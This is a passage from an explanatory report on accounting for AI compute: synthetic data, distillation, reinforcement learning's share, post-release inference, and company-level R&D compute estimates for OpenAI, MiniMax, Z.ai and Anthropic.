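The case against counting the rejected 3 trillion is that no update used them. Someone who obtained the finished dataset could train the same model without generating them again. Developers also discard much of the web text they collect, and nobody counts the rejected pages toward training compute. Including rejected samples could also make a carefully filtered model look wasteful.

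Filtering may be the reason the data is useful. If a teacher solves a maths problem correctly once in eight attempts, the developer needs about eight attempts to get one correct solution to train on. *Reuse your FLOPs* puts this compute at 2 × R × N × D, where R is the number of attempts before one is correct and D is the number of tokens in each. With R = 8, generation takes 16N per useful token, compared with 6N for training on it once. Anyone who follows the same recipe with the same teacher needs about this much compute.

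The argument for counting is stronger if the total is meant to show how much compute it would take to reproduce the model. Rejected samples from the process that produced the final dataset then belong in the cumulative training total. Batches from prompts the developer tried and abandoned belong in the development total, because someone who already knew the method could skip them. Reporting the share of samples kept would let readers make either calculation. The European Union's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward its threshold.

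### Distillation and the teacher's own training

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher may write text for the student, as in the synthetic data example. Alternatively, it may read the student's training text and supply its probabilities for every next token, which the student learns to match. The teacher then makes a forward pass over all the training data:

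Teacher's inference ÷ student's training = 2 × teacher's parameters ÷ (6 × student's parameters)

Inference by a teacher more than three times the student's size therefore uses more compute than training the student. With a 100-billion-parameter teacher, a 10-billion-parameter student and 10 trillion tokens, the student's training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher's inference takes 2 × 10^24. A developer who saves the teacher's probabilities can reuse them for other students, and would then have to divide the teacher's compute among the students or list it separately.

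Leaving out the teacher's inference can noticeably lower a published total. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8N FLOP per token for a model's own attempts, where N is the number of parameters, but only 6N for expert solutions, on the grounds that they require no generation. The experiment used existing solutions, but producing them also took compute. The paper's least compute-intensive method first trains a model of about 7 billion parameters on 46,000 solutions, three times each, which takes 2.43 × 10^19 FLOP. If a teacher ten times as large wrote those solutions, at about 4,200 tokens each, including its 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP would raise the method's total from 3.63 × 10^19 to 6.3 × 10^19. The competing method also trains on expert solutions, so its total of 6.65 × 10^19 would rise too, and the ranking would probably stay the same.

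Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not settle the separate question of whether to include the compute that trained the teacher. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, Epoch AI's database adds the compute used for reinforcement learning to all of GPT-3's pre-training compute. This fits the rule of tracing weights back through their checkpoints, since InstructGPT began with GPT-3's weights. A student, by contrast, normally starts with its own weights and gets only outputs from the teacher.

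Suppose the example model's teacher also took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Including all of that would nearly double the example model's cumulative training total. This would be reasonable if the developer had trained the teacher only to produce data for this model. If the teacher's training didn't count, the developer could lower the total by moving most of the training into a model it never releases. Including all of it makes less sense if the teacher is a commercial model with many other uses. If the 1 trillion tokens were 1% of the teacher's total output, a proportional share of its training would be 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A customer who bought the tokens would probably not know the teacher's training compute or what share of its output they had bought. The teacher may have had a teacher too, and ordinary web text now contains the outputs of many models, so a complete count has no clear stopping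 point.

As with shared experiments, it is best to report the teacher model's compute on a separate line, and to name the teacher. A statement that there was no teacher is also useful. For example, Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that, "contrary to some rumors", Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outsiders could not have established from the model itself.

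With the teacher's training left on its own line, the example model's totals are now:

| Part | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 |
| Rollouts: generation | 1.28 × 10^23 |
| Rollouts: updates | 3.84 × 10^23 |
| **Final-run total** | **6.51 × 10^24** |
| Synthetic data from the teacher | 2 × 10^23 |
| **Cumulative training total** | **6.71 × 10^24** |
| Architecture search, trial runs and abandoned run | 1.536 × 10^25 |
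| **Development total** | **2.207 × 10^25** |

### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier training

No leading American company has published the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning for a 2026 model. The available figures mostly cover post-training as a whole, and they use different measures:

| Model | Post-training's share of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.6% of FLOP | Disclosed by OpenAI |
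| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% of chip-hours | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5% of cost, including V3's training | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 20% of compute | Outside estimate |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 9% of chip-hours | Disclosed by the Allen Institute for AI |
| Most language models before late 2024 | About 1% of compute | Estimate by Epoch AI |

The two figures for R1 show how much an estimate can differ from what a developer discloses, although DeepSeek's price per chip-hour is uncertain and a share of cost may not equal a share of FLOP. Olmo 3 has the most detailed records, but its developer has far less compute than the largest companies.

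For those companies, the evidence shows that the share has grown but not how large it is. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources that complete frontier post-training now requires with the situation in pre-training at the start of 2023. He was describing how hard it has become for outsiders to take part, and gave no percentage. Radar Digital reported in December that Anthropic had disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure is an upper limit for pre-training and post-training combined, with no breakdown between them.

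Epoch AI's 2025 article cites one estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI expected that such growth could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up most of the compute budget and be limited by the available chips.

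Post-training's share can also rise without any extra reinforcement learning. In a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training give the same performance as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer reasoning training. Post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% only because pre-training shrinks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made this kind of saving with GPT-5, which probably used less total compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 but performed better.

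Reinforcement learning compute should therefore be listed separately, even in a final-run total. Epoch AI thinks an extra unit of compute probably improves current frontier models more in reasoning training than in pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ in capability because they divide it differently. If a developer hasn't disclosed how a model's compute was divided, any single percentage is a guess. If an analyst knew only the example model's pre-training compute, 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a post-training share of 5% would imply a final-run total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50% would imply 1.2 × 10^25.

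## Counting inference after release

None of the example model's totals includes inference after release. Analysts who want to include it may mean either compute per task or lifetime compute. Compute per task is what the model uses on one question or job, and it affects how well the model does. Lifetime compute is the sum over every task and every user until the model goes out of service. More users increase lifetime compute, which raises cost and energy use without making the model more capable.

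### When serving overtakes training

A forward pass takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes 6. If a model with N active parameters trained on D tokens and has since processed T tokens for users, serving has used as much compute as pre-training when:

2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, so T = 3 × D

N cancels out, so the size of the model makes no difference. The example model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its inference compute equals its final training compute after 30 trillion tokens. Matching its development total of 2.207 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 110 trillion.

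T includes both input and output tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a general request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that size, 30 trillion tokens are about 3.3 billion requests.

Usage figures can overstate how many tokens need a forward pass. A model caches its intermediate results for text it has already read, so an agent that sends the same long history at every step can reuse them. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At that rate, the example model would reach break-even in two weeks. But if each request had 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and 80% of the input came from the cache, only 23% of the tokens would need a forward pass, and break-even would take a little over two months.

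Long texts increase the compute per token, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. In a transformer of the usual proportions, this adds a fraction c/(6d) to the 2N operations, where c is the number of earlier tokens and d is the model's width. At a width of 12,000, a token with 8,000 others before it takes 11% more compute, and one with 128,000 before it takes 2.8 times as much. Outsiders can't assume a closed model follows this formula. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, reports that the wait for the first word of an answer grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

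As with searches, chip-hours are a better measure of cost and energy than FLOP. The chips must read the model's weights from memory to write a token, but they can share each read among all the requests in a batch. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open model Kimi K2.6, a general request takes about 9 milliseconds of the rack's time in a batch of 100 but only 1.5 in a batch of 870, although the number of operations per request is the same. Kimi also uses a form of attention that takes three to four times as many operations when writing, yet saves time because the chips read less from memory.

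A lifetime total should also cover copies that other companies run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting the inference Microsoft runs on OpenAI's models for its own customers might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. Nobody has the complete figure for a model with downloadable weights. Inference is already a large expense for the developers themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on it in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on research and development compute.

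### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer who expects heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model on more data. Training then takes more compute, but every token served afterwards takes less. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the best balance. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula DeepMind published in 2022 that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training tokens:

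Predicted error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The formula was originally used to find the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the error and look for the N and D that minimise the total compute for training and serving, 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T. The table shows this calculation for four versions of the example model, all with the same predicted error and T = 30 trillion.

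| Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training (FLOP) | Serving (FLOP) | Sum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 |
| 70 billion | 14.6 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 50 billion | 23.1 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 35 billion | 43.4 trillion | 9.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

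Halving the parameters raises pre-training compute by 15% but lowers the sum of pre-training and inference compute by 17%. The smaller model takes less compute overall once users have sent it more than about 9 trillion tokens, so the original size is better for a developer who expects only a few trillion.

Sardana and colleagues concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla law implies. They trained 47 models to test this, and quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. But a formula fitted only to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much extra tokens help at extreme ratios. The 35-billion-parameter version in the table, with about 1,240 tokens per parameter, might therefore need more data than the formula predicts.

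This practice weakens the link between training compute and capability. The 50-billion-parameter version took more compute to train than the original only because its developer expected more users.

### Exchanging training compute for inference

A developer can also train a weaker model and let it work longer on each task. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early measurement of this trade-off. Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaZero to play the board game Hex, varying both the training compute and the amount of search before each move. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search compute to play equally well.

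Whether the exchange saves compute depends on how often people use the model. If Jones's rate applied to the example model and its developer cut pre-training from 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a general request of 9,000 tokens would take 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10^15. The developer would save compute overall only if the model served fewer than 214 million requests. The rate for language models could be quite different.

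Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) compared several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, including tree search and generating many answers with the same model. It found that a developer could often cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times as much inference compute per task. Generating many answers works best when they are easy to check, as when a program comes with tests.

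Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, brought this exchange into ordinary products. They are less clear as evidence because their training also differs from that of earlier models. Kaplan compares several OpenAI models in an article on using pre-training loss to slow AI development. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. But o1 had more reinforcement learning and also writes more before answering, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

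### Raising the compute limit in agent tests

To measure the effect of inference compute alone, a tester has to keep the model fixed and vary only the compute it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in 2026 with agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI researchers raised the limit on tokens per task and recorded how the results changed. An agent could use the tokens in one long attempt or several shorter ones.

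| Tasks | Token budget per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Up to 50 million, and over 100 million for the latest models | Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million or more |
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro) | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
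| "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million | No model finished it with less |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | The usual budget | Every model stopped improving within it |

AISI does not specify whether the 25% and 22% are percentage points or relative gains.

AISI uses the 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per hacking task increased the horizon for the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the horizon's upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

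A fixed limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the research organisation METR, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. Its rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than proportionally, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. The analysis also covers only tasks that some agent solved.

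AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This would explain the HealthBench result. Similarly, ten attempts make at least one success more likely, but that is only useful if the agent or its user can tell which attempt worked.

### Why a single sum misleads

The table shows how much compute the example model uses for three sizes of task, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The figures leave out the compute for attention and assume that no tokens come from the cache.

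| Task | Tokens | Compute per task (FLOP) | Tasks needed to equal the final-run total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 9,000 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 3.6 billion |
| Agent with a small budget | 2.5 million | 5 × 10^17 | 13 million |
| Agent with a large budget | 50 million | 10^19 | 650,000 |

Adding the compute for one large agent task to the final-run total of 6.51 × 10^24 FLOP would increase it by less than two parts in a million, so the total is almost the same whether the task's budget is small or large. Yet in AISI's tests, moving from the small budget to the large one raised the horizon of the best models from 2 hours to 14.

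Adding lifetime inference compute makes a model's total depend on how much people use it. Once users have sent the example model 30 trillion tokens, its total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the final-run total. An identical model that nobody used would stay at 6.51 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who read these totals as a measure of capability would wrongly conclude that the used model was stronger.

The amount of training compute that a unit of inference can replace depends on the task, so no single rate converts one into the other. Jones found a steady rate in Hex, while on HealthBench extra inference soon stopped helping. Adding training and lifetime inference still makes sense for estimating a model's environmental burden, with both measured in energy.

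A report on a model's capability is better if it states training compute beside compute per task. For the example model, with invented scores, it might read: "The final training run used 6.51 × 10^24 FLOP. The model solves 40% of tasks with up to 5 × 10^17 FLOP each and 55% with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and the score is still rising." The compute per task should include the compute used by failed attempts and by any other model that helps choose the answer. The report should also give the token limit, since outsiders seldom know the parameter count needed to calculate the FLOP. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

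### Growth in inference capacity

The number of tokens the world's chips can produce depends on the length of the requests. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6 at 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could produce 500 million output tokens per second.

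The most recent growth figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure of chip performance, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. In May 2026 Epoch AI projected growth of 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size. The methods differ, so the higher figure does not show that growth has sped up.

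Other published rates describe hardware that companies use for training and research as well as inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity companies add each quarter, rather than the total, has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

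Demand seems to be growing faster than any of these. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, as did an outside estimate of the total for all providers. Neither figure accounts for model size, so total inference compute may have grown by much less. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

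## Estimating a company's whole research compute from its accounts

Outsiders can rarely add up the compute used in the experiments behind a single model, because they would need the developer's logs. But they sometimes know how much a company spent on compute, from its accounts or from documents that reached the press. Researchers at Epoch AI have used such figures to estimate the share of a company's R&D compute that goes into final training runs. The estimate applies to the whole company over a period, and it is a share of spending rather than of operations.

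### From reported spending to a share

Denain and Wu worked out the share as follows.

1. Take the company's reported spending on R&D compute in a period, without the inference it runs for customers.
2. List the models it released in a period of the same length that starts one quarter later. The delay allows for the months between paying for a model's compute and releasing the model.
3. Estimate the final-run total of each model in FLOP. If the company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, count the base model's training once.
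4. Convert the FLOP into dollars.
5. Add up the dollars and divide by the R&D spending.

The conversion in step 4 is the hardware formula turned round, with a price added:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They drew values from the ranges for utilisation and price 50,000 times to see how much the result could vary. Each draw used the same price and the same utilisation for every model, in the case of price because they reasoned that it depends more on the market than on the model. An error in either therefore does not average out across models.

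The price affects only the numerator, because the R&D spending is already in dollars. If the true price was twice the assumed one, the true share is twice the estimate.

The remainder covers everything outside the final runs, including experiments, basic research, models the company never released, and synthetic data. Because the numerator includes only final runs, a company that generates a lot of training data will have a lower share than if Denain and Wu had used cumulative training totals.

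### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI first applied the method to OpenAI. According to reports in The Information and The New York Times, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" (spread in the accounts) over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion of R&D compute.

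The largest final run in the estimate is GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and the dates than about the FLOP, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, so it calculated the cost directly from these ranges:

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

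Values near the middle give:

70,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $400 million

The cost is $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.19 billion with all three at the high end. All three are unlikely to be off in the same direction by that much. If they vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, the 80% range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million.

The other models cost far less. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI gives a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The logarithmic midpoint, 2.2 × 10^25, costs about $31 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. For the video generator Sora Turbo, the range is 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or about $1.4 million to $140 million at the same rates. Epoch AI's total for all the final runs is roughly $500 million, so most of it comes from the estimate for GPT-4.5.

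That total is about a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly classed as training. A reader who took "training compute" in the company's accounts to mean final training runs would overestimate spending on those runs about sixfold.

### Results for three companies

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. This let Denain and Wu repeat the calculation, and in March they published these central estimates. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

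| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share | Cost of final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

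All three shares have wide error bars. They are also a poor basis for estimating a single model's development total from its final run. The example model's final run is 29% of its development total. The final-run share for the whole company would be lower if the company also used compute for basic research or unreleased models, neither of which belongs in the example model's total.

### How far the assumptions move the shares

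The final runs' share of R&D spending does not depend much on OpenAI's amortisation period. If the $1 billion was the full cost of research compute in 2024, R&D spending was $4 billion and the share rises to 12%. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead of two, spending was $6 billion and the share falls to 8%. Part of the $1 billion may also have been a charge for research that OpenAI paid for in earlier years, in which case even a two-year period implies less than $2 billion of new spending in 2024. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

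The choice of period has a much larger effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI included it because its list of models runs to the end of March. If Epoch AI had compared 2024 spending only with models released in 2024, the final runs would have come to about $80 million, or less than 2% of R&D spending. When a company has one very large run, the share spent on final runs depends on whether the period includes it.

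However, these errors are unlikely to be large enough to make final training runs a majority of the spending. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.19 billion, the other models $80 million and all R&D compute only $4 billion, final runs would still have been 32% of the spending. The finding that they were a minority at OpenAI is therefore much more reliable than the 9.6% figure.

MiniMax's share is less certain because much of it depends on a guess about the cost of training its video generator, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough about the model for a precise estimate, and Denain and Wu put the cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models, but that is thin evidence for a figure that affects the share so much.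 Denain and Wu describe $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute, but it is 56% of the $32 million that a share of 22.6% implies. Medians of uncertain quantities need not add up exactly, which may explain some of the gap.

Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding back Hailuo 02 raises the share to roughly 16% using the low estimate for that model and 48% using the high one.

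Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low an estimate for MiniMax's other models, because they removed Hailuo's final training from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equaled its share of revenue, the other models' final runs would be 18% of the remaining R&D spending.

Z.ai's figure, by contrast, is probably too high. The company reported what it paid outside computing providers, but it also owns and leases some equipment. Counting that equipment would enlarge the denominator and reduce the share. Denain and Wu believe Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers, so the correction may be small. MiniMax's figure doesn't have this problem because the company uses only cloud services.

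Reinforcement learning makes the conversion from FLOP to dollars less certain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and for fine-tuning on example answers. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20%, but their appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail, gives 1–10%. The table shows the effect on the example model, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and a price of $2 per H800 chip-hour.

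| Part of the final run | FLOP | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | 23% | $14.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning, range in the main text | 5.12 × 10^23 | 10% | $2.9 million |
| Reinforcement learning, range in the appendix | 5.12 × 10^23 | 3.2% | $9.1 million |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 8% of the final run's operations, but 16% of its cost under the first range and 38% under the second. The whole final run costs 35% more under the second range than under the first. The effect on MiniMax and Z.ai depends on how much reinforcement learning went into their models in 2025.

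A smaller problem affects the estimate for MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample whose developer reported training in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s for that format, about 1.5 times their 16-bit figure. The 8-bit peak is usually twice the 16-bit peak, and using that ratio would lower M2's estimated cost by 24%.

### From a share of dollars to a share of operations

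An analyst can correct the shares for the lower utilisation of experiments. If s is the final runs' share of spending and r is their utilisation divided by that of the other work, then at equal prices:

Final runs' share of FLOP = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

If final runs reached twice the utilisation of other R&D (r = 2), they would account for 18% of the operations at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. For final runs to make up half of the operations, r would have to be 9.4 at OpenAI but only 3.4 at MiniMax (last column of the results table). A ratio of 3.4 is large but conceivable for a company whose experiments leave many chips idle. Reinforcement learning reduces r, because it lowers the utilisation of the final runs.

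Counting chips avoids the need for prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing capacity used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These estimates combine research, training and inference, so an analyst who wants R&D compute still has to find out how each company divides its chips among them.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

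A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu also cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai, another follower, does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

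The case for MiniMax is weaker than it looks, because most of the gap between its share and OpenAI's comes from the estimate for Hailuo, a video generator, while the exchanges with Claude would mainly have helped MiniMax's language models. Without Hailuo, the interval for MiniMax includes the central estimates for both other companies.

A share of spending is also an indirect measure of how much experimentation a company needs. If a follower gets by with half the leader's experiments and trains a model half as expensive, its share is the same as the leader's. The two Chinese companies spent far less than OpenAI outside their final runs, about $109 million and $189 million compared with $4.5 billion, but they also trained less expensive models and had less money to spend.

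Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide ranges, provide no strong evidence for or against the idea. A better test would compare the experiments that a leader and a follower each needed for models of the same kind and similar capability. Nobody can make that comparison from company-wide spending.

### Anthropic's securities filing

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would disclose their compute spending when they went public. Anthropic did so seven months later in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion was for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports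 that most of the expense went to R&D and that, by Anthropic's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

These proportions put R&D above $4.5 billion and customer inference below $3 billion. Anthropic therefore spent nearly as much on R&D compute in six months as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent in all of 2024, and possibly more. R&D did not necessarily take over two-thirds of the expense, since some of it may fit neither use. Comparing this split with another company's would also require checking how each company classifies its employees' own use of its models and the programs that screen customers' requests for misuse.

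This split does not separate final runs from experiments, because both are R&D, but a rough upper limit on cost is still possible for some models. Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 3% of $4.5 billion. At 10% utilisation, which might be realistic for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning, the cost would be about $560 million, or 12%. Any one of these models therefore probably took a small part of half a year's R&D compute. Several models together could have taken much more, and the limit does not cover the largest models, which may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

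Anthropic's later accounts show why analysts need to match periods carefully when spending grows fast. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than for the whole first half. For a model released in October, using third-quarter spending would give a denominator 2.2 times as large as using the average quarter of the first half.

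The price of compute also changed. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher cost. Each dollar spent on that compute bought fewer chip-hours, so a rise in spending overstates the rise in computing. Pricing the final runs at a standard $2 per chip-hour would also understate their cost, and therefore their share of R&D spending, because the R&D total reflects the higher prices.

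Shares from earlier years may not hold now that companies spend much more. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and estimates that OpenAI's triples each year. At that pace, OpenAI would spend nine times as much in 2026 as in 2024. The 9.6% share describes only 2024, and OpenAI's final runs may have grown faster or slower than its total spending since then.

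### A snapshot of one week

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation for one week in July. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company said it tracks this because how developers divide their compute shows what they are concentrating on, and because compute is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data so they can monitor such figures. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

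A single week is a poor guide to the share of compute that goes to final runs, even if a company lists them separately. Suppose the example model's developer had 10,000 chips and used 2,000 of them for pre-training over 87 days. Pre-training would take 20% of the chips in any week during that time and none in other weeks, for a yearly average of just under 5%. Accounts for six months or a year smooth out these swings but hide the timing of individual runs.

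### Categories for regular reports

Dean and Larsen propose categories that would let outsiders compare companies' allocations. They measure everything in chip-hours, converted to a common type of chip, which removes differences in price but not in utilisation. The right-hand column shows which categories the parts of a final run and its training data would belong to.

| Category | What it includes | Parts of a model's training |
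|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Inference for customers through apps, websites and direct connections to the model | Answers that the company later trains on, as a separate part of the category |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that check for misuse | None |
| Internal inference | Evaluations, the company's own coding agents and rollouts in reinforcement learning | Generation of rollouts |
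| Capabilities R&D | Experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, and training of more capable models | Pre-training, synthetic data and updates to the weights |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on what models can do | Possibly some safety training |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use | None |

Dean and Larsen would further divide internal inference by whether it helps make models more capable. They would count research that improves both safety and capability as capabilities work. They admit that the boundary has many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters less than preventing companies from hiding capabilities research by classifying it as something else.

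The separate line for customer answers that are also used in training helps anyone counting a model's compute, because a total that treated all customer inference as unrelated to training would miss them. Listing idle chips separately also helps, because a company's accounts can include the cost of idle chips in R&D without showing it separately.

Readers still could not work out the final runs' share of compute from these categories. Pre-training would be in the same category as the experiments that preceded it, and a reinforcement learning run would be split between two categories, with its rollouts under internal inference and its updates under capabilities R&D. The logs behind the report would also include each R&D job's code and datasets and links to any other jobs it started. Using these logs and the saved checkpoints, a company could trace which jobs led to the released weights and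 publish their chip-hours as a separate line.

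## What the law counts toward a training-compute threshold

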